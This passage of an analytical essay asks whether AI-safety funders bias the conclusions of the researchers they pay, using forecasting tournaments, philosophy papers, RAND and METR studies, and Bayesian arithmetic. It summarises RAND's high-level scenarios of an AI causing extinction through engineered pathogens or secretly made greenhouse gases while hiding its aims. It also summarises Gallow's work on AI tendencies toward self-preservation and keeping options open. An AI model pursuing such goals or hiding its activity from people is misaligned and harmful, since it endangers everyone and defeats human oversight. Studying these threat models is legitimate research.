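On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. A simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the typical participant. The institute found no link between how accurate people were in the short run and how worried they were about 2100. These results neither confirm nor refute the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, though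 their surprise at AI's progress gives them some reason to reconsider it. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

This case is unusual because the institute produced its skeptical result before its large grant from Open Philanthropy, which did not pay specifically for the tournament. In December 2022, six weeks after forecasting closed, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research over the next three years, and the prize followed in 2023. While partly funded by that grant, the institute published the check that embarrassed the skeptics. A suspicious reader might attribute the check to the grant, but the test scores and the Olympiad result were public, and anyone with the forecasts could have done the same arithmetic. The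 institute also reported that the check settled nothing about extinction, which a group trying to flatter its funder could have left out.

### Philosophers on safety money

Two philosophers provide better tests of independence, because nobody paid them specifically to disagree. One of them, Thorstad, argued against the singularity hypothesis, the idea of explosive self-improvement, while he worked at the Global Priorities Institute. Open Philanthropy had given the institute general support. The institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* later invited research on extinction, humanity's loss of power and dictatorships that use AI, without specifying what the research should conclude.

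Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs intelligence to keep growing at a rate that nobody has justified. Like Epoch's researchers, he expects scarcer ideas and bottlenecks to slow research. He also points to physical limits and to the diminishing returns that more computing power has tended to bring. In chess, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant amount to a program's rating. If ability in general works like this, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear improvement. The natural reply is that a chess rating may be a poor measure of intelligence, since a small gain in ability can open up new kinds of work.

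J. Dmitri Gallow was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety for part of 2023. Open Philanthropy stopped funding the center that autumn. His paper "Instrumental Divergence" examines the claim that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities. Many arguments for catastrophe use some version of this claim, as does the second step of the basic case.

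Gallow asked what an agent with randomly picked desires would tend to choose. He found that it leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that leave it more options later. The last tendency appears when one door leads to three possible outcomes and another leads to only one. If the agent's liking for each outcome is random, its favorite of the four is behind the first door 75% of the time. But he did not find that the agent generally tends to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

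A critic can answer that developers don't choose goals at random. They train AI to achieve difficult things, and Jenner and Treutlein replied to Grace that power is most useful for difficult objectives. A critic who argues this defends the worry about AI that people would actually build, but gives up the broader claim that nearly all goals lead AI to seek power.

Neither Gallow nor Thorstad risked much by reaching a skeptical conclusion. Gallow's career was in academic philosophy, and his fellowship lasted only months. Thorstad was on a fixed-term post and found a job at Vanderbilt University, and he could expect journals in his discipline to judge his work by different standards than a safety donor would. Still, both were closer than any contest winner to the position of a grantee who reaches a conclusion that is awkward for the funder while being paid by that funder.

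### RAND and METR

RAND's study of extinction has the right kind of conclusion, but it isn't clear that safety donors paid for it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He proposed the project himself and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. They didn't ask whether AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could, and they tested three methods:

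- **Nuclear war** would probably fail. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too widely scattered, and the explosions could not produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Engineered diseases** could plausibly work. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild the species, so AI would need a combination of pathogens and some way to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
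- **Heating the planet** could also work. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, if AI managed to have them made in secret.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. He supported AI safety research but opposed shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He therefore fits two of the five meanings of "skeptical", because he thought that catastrophe was far from certain and that the benefits were worth some risk.

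Critics replied that he had tested the wrong thing. They argued that humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, and that an AI that already ruled the world would have no need to hurry. It could order some people to make the weapons and others to use them. Vermeer's conditions include control over physical systems and help from people, so the critics are disputing how hard those are to get. RAND's team deliberately left out outcomes short of extinction, though many safety donors fear those just as much.

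RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, most of it from government. Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the philanthropic adviser Longview are among the donors. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025, the month the study came out, for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit. He put it into policy training, RAND's graduate school, a center for the study of China and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND evidently lets its staff doubt what some of its donors fear, but none of these records mentions the extinction study, so they don't show that a donor paid for it.

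METR's trial has the opposite problem, because its conclusion isn't skeptical in any of the five senses, regardless of who funded it. In early 2025 METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a roughly 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Many people took METR's result as proof that AI slows programmers down. In a post on how it had presented the result, METR (2025) said it suspected this conclusion might not be true. It was more confident in its finding that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

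METR repeated the study from August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown (METR 2026). METR considered these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The study therefore missed the tasks and people that AI helped most, and METR thought the real speedup was probably larger.

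In a later METR survey (2026), respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

None of this concerns the chance of catastrophe. At most, the first trial was weak evidence that AI would take a long time to speed up AI research, and METR's later data undermined most of that evidence.

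### The cases side by side

| Funder and money | Who | Finding | Meaning of "skeptical" | Did the funder ask for criticism? | What the funder did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, $231,000 contract | Good Judgment's superforecasters | Risk mostly lower than Carlsmith's estimate | Catastrophe is far from certain | Yes | Allowed the reviews to appear beside the report |
| Open Philanthropy, $225,000 in prizes | Six contest winners | Markets expect no AGI soon; several arguments for disaster are weak | Slow progress; gaps in arguments; catastrophe is far from certain | Yes | Said the judges' views had moved little |
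| Open Philanthropy, $75,000 prize and $6.3 million in grants | Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.38% by 2100 | Catastrophe is very unlikely | No, but it rewarded the result | Called it the best recent challenge to its views |
| Open Philanthropy, general support for the Global Priorities Institute | Thorstad | The case for explosive self-improvement lacks support | Gap in an argument | No | No public reaction |
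| Center for AI Safety, fellowship | Gallow | Most goals don't clearly lead AI to seek resources | Gap in an argument | No | No public reaction |

Open Philanthropy's money appears in the first four rows, but this may reflect its record-keeping more than its tolerance for skeptical results. It publishes a page for most of its grants, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists little more than names and amounts. A skeptical paper funded by a private donor may not mention the funding at all.

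### No count of what grantees conclude

AI Impacts and Epoch AI are not the only cases. Academics have begun to study the donors as a sector, as Campos and Schiff do in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, but nobody seems to have counted how many grantees end up more worried, less worried or no different.

A list made by searching for dissent can't show what share of safety-funded studies reached skeptical conclusions. Six skeptical studies would be 30% of the total if safety donors had paid for 20 studies of whether AI is dangerous, but 1% if they had paid for 600. Searching longer would add names to the list without revealing the total. The search also favors openly skeptical work. Anyone looking for skeptics will quickly find an essay called "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", but could easily miss a negative result on page 40 of a technical report about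 testing a model for some dangerous ability.

The cases with a known total don't help much. The judges picked six of the contest's 135 entries because they were good challenges, so the winners' skepticism doesn't show whether the other 129 were skeptical. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers include only those who let him publish their comments. The tournament's records include everyone who finished, but the participants were forecasters, and most of them weren't safety grantees.

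For a proper count, someone could draw a random sample of the AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in one year and collect whatever the grantees published in the next three years. Readers who didn't know the funder would then sort each publication by the five meanings of "skeptical", with further categories for work that confirms the danger and work that takes no position. Work that takes no position would probably be the largest group, because so much of the money pays for engineering, training and security. The count would still miss reports that grantees never finished or decided not to publish, which is where the effects of a funder discouraging dissent would appear.

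## How much a few cases can prove

The argument that safety funding leaves people free to reach their own conclusions rests on perhaps half a dozen grantees, most of whom turned up in searches for dissenters. These cases badly weaken the theory that funders dictate conclusions, but they barely affect the theory that funders select people who already agree with them. The arithmetic below shows why, using numbers invented for illustration unless the text names a source.

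### Two funders with the same grant list

Suppose 100 researchers could study whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and 60 are worried and 40 skeptical. A funder backs 30% of the worried researchers and 5% of the skeptics, so it funds 18 worried researchers and 2 skeptics. It tells none of them what to write, and the two skeptics can publish their doubts, keep their grants and truthfully report that nobody pressured them. But anyone who judges expert opinion by the funded papers will think 90% of researchers are worried, when the real figure is 60%.

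Worried researchers outnumber skeptics in the field by 1.5 to 1, and the funder is six times as likely to back a worried researcher as a skeptic, so worried researchers outnumber skeptics among grantees by 9 to 1. An outsider would need to know that factor of six to work out the field's ratio from the grantees', and the factor depends on the people the funder turned down.

A second hypothetical funder works in a field with 90 worried researchers and 10 skeptics, and backs 20% of each group regardless of their views. It also ends up with 18 worried grantees and 2 skeptics. The two grant lists look the same, even though only the first funder distorted the literature.

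A third funder could get nearly the same list by treating every applicant fairly. In the first field, all 60 worried researchers might apply but only 7 of the 40 skeptics, because the topic puts the rest off. If the funder backs 30% of the applicants from each group, it will fund 18 worried researchers and about 2 skeptics.

### What happens when selection repeats

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, simulated how a selective funder affects a field over many rounds. In their model, 20 researchers compare two options, A and B, which might be medical treatments. A works 50% of the time and B 45%. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

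The researchers' methods differ, so the same treatment succeeds more often in some people's trials than in others'. A company that sells treatment B pays anyone whose methods overstate B's success rate by more than a set margin, for example three percentage points. The money only lets them run more trials and doesn't change their beliefs or methods.

The extra trials give colleagues more data from the researchers the company favors. They also influence newcomers, who replace departing researchers and tend to copy the methods of the most productive ones. If two researchers each run 75 trials a round and one gets money for another 100, a newcomer is more than twice as likely to learn the funded researcher's methods as the other's. Even modest funding made the field noticeably less likely to settle on A, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The company had this influence only if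 the researchers' methods differed to begin with, because otherwise it could not favor some methods over others.

In Holman and Bruner's model, adding an independent funder that rewards merit made things worse still. The funder supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who would run 60 alone but runs 80 with the company's help gets a second grant, while a colleague who runs 70 unaided gets nothing. The independent funder helped only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

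One objection is that no real funder knows in advance whose methods will favor it. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) simulates a company that starts out ignorant and learns from the results of the people it pays. The company could still pull the field away from the truth, but only if it made some of its choices at random. Otherwise it committed too early to a few people who had looked favorable by luck. So a selective funder that is still learning will pay for some unwelcome results, and a handful of funded dissenters is not evidence against selection.

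*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a 2025 paper, describes the same process in technology companies' funding of academics, in which industry picks people with favorable views "and otherwise leaves them to their own devices". The main evidence Grace's and Sevilla's defenders can offer is also that funders left them alone.

The models fit AI safety in some respects. Grants pay for papers, and papers attract students and further grants. An assessor at the Survival and Flourishing Fund who is impressed by a long publication list may be looking at papers Open Philanthropy paid for. But in both simulations the right answer is known and the company wants the wrong one, whereas nobody knows whether the worried researchers are wrong. If they are right, the same selection would bring the field to the truth sooner. The models are a reason to put less weight on agreement among grantees,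 but not to believe the opposite of what they agree on.

### What the dissents should do to a reader's beliefs

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move someone between rival explanations. Each explanation has a prior probability, meaning how likely it seemed before the evidence. The rule multiplies this by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to 100%.

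Suppose three explanations start out equally likely, at one third each: funders dictate conclusions, funders select researchers who already agree with them, or funding has no influence. The evidence is that several grantees dissented in public and their funders renewed the grants. Under dictation that should be rare, with a probability of perhaps 0.05, though a shrewd funder might tolerate a few critics for show. Under selection the probability might be 0.7, since fewer skeptics get funded but the funder has no need to punish those who do. With no influence it might be 0.9, since even a neutral funder sometimes drops people for other reasons.

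Because the priors are equal, they cancel out. The three probabilities add up to 1.65, so the updated probability of dictation is 0.05/1.65, or about 3%, compared with 42% for selection and 55% for no influence.

The evidence counts strongly against dictation, because it was 14 times as likely under selection, and 18 times as likely under no influence, as under dictation. It barely distinguishes selection from no influence, because it was only 1.3 times as likely under no influence as under selection. Renewed grants are roughly what we would expect under either.

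Other inputs give other answers:

| Change to the inputs | Dictation | Selection | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 42% | 55% |
| Dictation starts at 80%, the others at 10% each | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Evidence has probability 0.3 under dictation | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| Both of the changes above | 60% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Evidence has probability 0.3 under selection | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| Evidence has probability 0.9 under selection | 3% | 49% | 49% |

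Someone who starts out 80% sure that funders dictate conclusions should drop to 20%. Dictation remains the more likely explanation only for someone who started that sure and also thinks the evidence would be fairly likely under dictation. The second belief is defensible. Grace's list gave donors little reason to stop giving, and Epoch's biggest grant came after its three best-known skeptics had left, so a controlling funder might have let both pass. The 0.05 probability assigned to the evidence under dictation is the easiest input to challenge.

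The last two rows differ only in how likely several dissents are under selection, which depends on the number of grantees. Suppose 10% of grantees dissent under selection. The chance of finding at least three dissenters is then 32% among 20 grantees and 89% among 50, and it is nearly certain among 100. If 40% dissent, as in the first example when the funder ignores opinions, finding at least three is nearly certain even among 20. So a few dissents are evidence against selection only if safety donors have paid very few people to study whether AI is dangerous.

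A member of Open Philanthropy's AI team has said publicly that the organization funded "hundreds of people" who have major disagreements with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Three dissenters are therefore too few to prove much. The hundreds would be much better evidence if the team member had also said how many people the organization funded in total, and how many of the hundreds thought the risk was smaller than Open Philanthropy did.

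The dissenters' cases aren't independent evidence, because most involve the same funder and a search for dissent turned them up. Five independent cases, each 1.3 times as likely with no influence as under selection, would raise even odds for no influence to about 3.7 to 1. If two or three tolerant grantmakers handled all of the cases, the evidence is closer to that of two or three independent cases than five.

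### What never gets written

Grantees may fear a punishment that the funder would never impose, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Suppose we add this fear as a fourth explanation and start all four at 25%. Under fear, it is still fairly likely, say 0.6, that several groups would dissent and have their grants renewed, because secure people speak up even when nervous ones don't. After we observe those cases, the probability of fear rises to 27%, while dictation falls to 2%. The renewals are therefore good evidence that funders don't punish dissent, but they do little to show that grantees believe this.

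The best-documented case of such fear involves Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), which some of their colleagues tried to stop. The paper notes that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Cremer worked, had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Cremer later wrote that they had published the 28th version after more than twenty reviews, and had lost collaborators and mentors. Some people agreed with them in private but asked not to be named. Others thanked them and said they wouldn't have dared to write it.

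A Forum user who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy called it inconceivable that the funder would cut off the institute over one paper. The user had spent a long time looking for a "smoking gun" and found none. Cremer largely agreed. She had asked the worried colleagues for their reasons and found them unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was bothered that people with power over junior researchers' jobs and funding had acted on the fear anyway. If she is right, examining the funder's decisions will never reveal the problem.

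Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes the problem from the funder's side. Open Philanthropy wrote that by default it got little pushback, and that potential grantees often feared criticism could cost them money. If its staff mentioned that some activity might be good, a grantee would occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee had good reasons to think it a bad idea. The post is about grantmaking in general, not AI, but a funder's passing remark that an argument seemed weak could similarly lead a grantee to change a draft against their better judgment.

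To get around this, the funder lets grantees answer a periodic survey anonymously. That should help with vague complaints, but it helps less with specific ones. As a former funder pointed out on the Forum, a detailed criticism usually reveals which grant it concerns.

Other testimony is more hostile and harder to check. In an account the writer called speculative, a critic on LessWrong claimed that Open Philanthropy never tells grantees what to avoid, but gives less and less to those who don't take the hint. Most of the forbidden subjects on the critic's list concerned politics and reputation, and doubting AI risk wasn't among them. The critic approved of the funding for AI Impacts but half expected it to end, because the group wanted to study whether AI could be sentient. If the funding had ended, outsiders would probably have blamed Grace's counterarguments. The official who mentioned the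 "hundreds of people" also wrote that most of the outside guesses he had seen about refusals were wrong.

After FTX collapsed, ten anonymous critics of effective altruism were asked for examples of criticism that fear had suppressed. They answered that there were naturally few, since people hadn't published it. A skeptical reader objected that the critics had chosen to publish anonymously and then cited their own anonymity as evidence that people must. Both points are fair, because a lack of published criticism could mean either that people are afraid or that they are content.

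*Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is much easier to speak up if you can withstand the worst outcome. The writer is surprised by reports of people suppressing their own criticism, but allows that this surprise may come from assuming that other people are in a position similar to the writer's. Thorstad had an academic career to fall back on, and Sevilla ran his own organization.

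The largest gap is probably the people who never entered the field because they found the argument for catastrophe absurd. In a discussion among forecasters published on the Forum, one compared this with religion. More people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so even a fair-minded newcomer finds the defenders better prepared. The defenders may still be right, but the strongest skeptical case may never have been written because nobody with the talent to write it cared enough. This can happen without any funder refusing anyone, and a list of grantees would not show it.

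Departures are ambiguous too. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil may have left Epoch to act on views they had always been free to hold, or to build things, which Epoch doesn't do. They may also have felt unwelcome among people who feared the outcomes they hoped for. Their long public record points to the first two reasons. Outsiders can't draw the same conclusion about a junior analyst who quietly leaves a safety group after a year. Someone who stays may be content, or may have learned to withhold some drafts.

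### Evidence that would separate selection from no influence

Four kinds of evidence would do more than another dozen dissenters.

A funder could give outsiders its old applications, including the ones it refused. One group of readers would score each applicant's view of the danger, and another would score the quality of the proposal with those passages removed. Neither group would know which applications had succeeded. If equally good proposals from worried and skeptical applicants succeeded equally often, the funder's choices aren't the source of the bias. A gap between success rates of 30% and 5% would show up clearly in 100 applications. Detecting a gap between 30% and 20% would take about 300 applications from each side, and fewer than 300 skeptics may ever have applied.

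A random sample of grantees' publications would show how common dissent is, but it would lack a comparison group. To compare conclusions by funder, someone would also need to choose a set of papers on the same question in advance and find out who paid for each. Medical researchers have done this repeatedly. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews that found industry-sponsored studies significantly more likely to favor the sponsor, although their methods were at least as good as those of independent studies. In technology research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) measured authors' ties to industry and found that research with such ties leaned toward certain topics.

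Comparing conclusions by funding source is harder for AI catastrophe than for drugs, because companies and universities test the same drugs, while few people without safety money have written about extinction by AI. The comparison also wouldn't show whether donors chose people who already agreed with them or whether the funding changed people's minds.

**Probabilities before and after funding.** Applicants could give their probability of catastrophe to a third party that the funder can't consult, once when they apply and again two years later. If those the funder backs start at 10% on average and those it refuses start at 4%, it is selecting people who agree with it, or at least ending up with them. If the funded group then rises to 15% while the refused group stays at 4%, something about being funded raised their estimates, perhaps the money, two years among worried colleagues, or both.

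The two groups would also differ in other ways, and a lottery would help with that. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that a second funder giving money at random made it harder for the company in their model to mislead the field. They suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check. If a safety funder gave out even a tenth of its research money this way, its own choices would have less influence on which research gets funded. It would also get a fair comparison between winners and losers, because only luck would separate them.

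Open Philanthropy encourages its staff to tell grantees their real chances of renewal and the criteria for it. If funders published those criteria when they made a grant, outsiders could check a refusal against them. A group that lost its money after a skeptical paper would have a strong complaint if it had met every published condition, but not if it had missed its targets. Publishing the criteria would test whether funders dictate conclusions more than whether they select grantees for their views, since a funder can write neutral renewal rules and still choose whom to fund in the first place. It would also do the most to reassure nervous grantees, who could see that their conclusions weren't among the conditions.

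Safety funders may have run the first or third of these checks privately. The only published parts are Open Philanthropy's anonymous survey, its advice to staff about renewals, and counts by funder from medicine and, in part, from research on social media. The first check would take a large funder the least work, because the applications are presumably already in its files.
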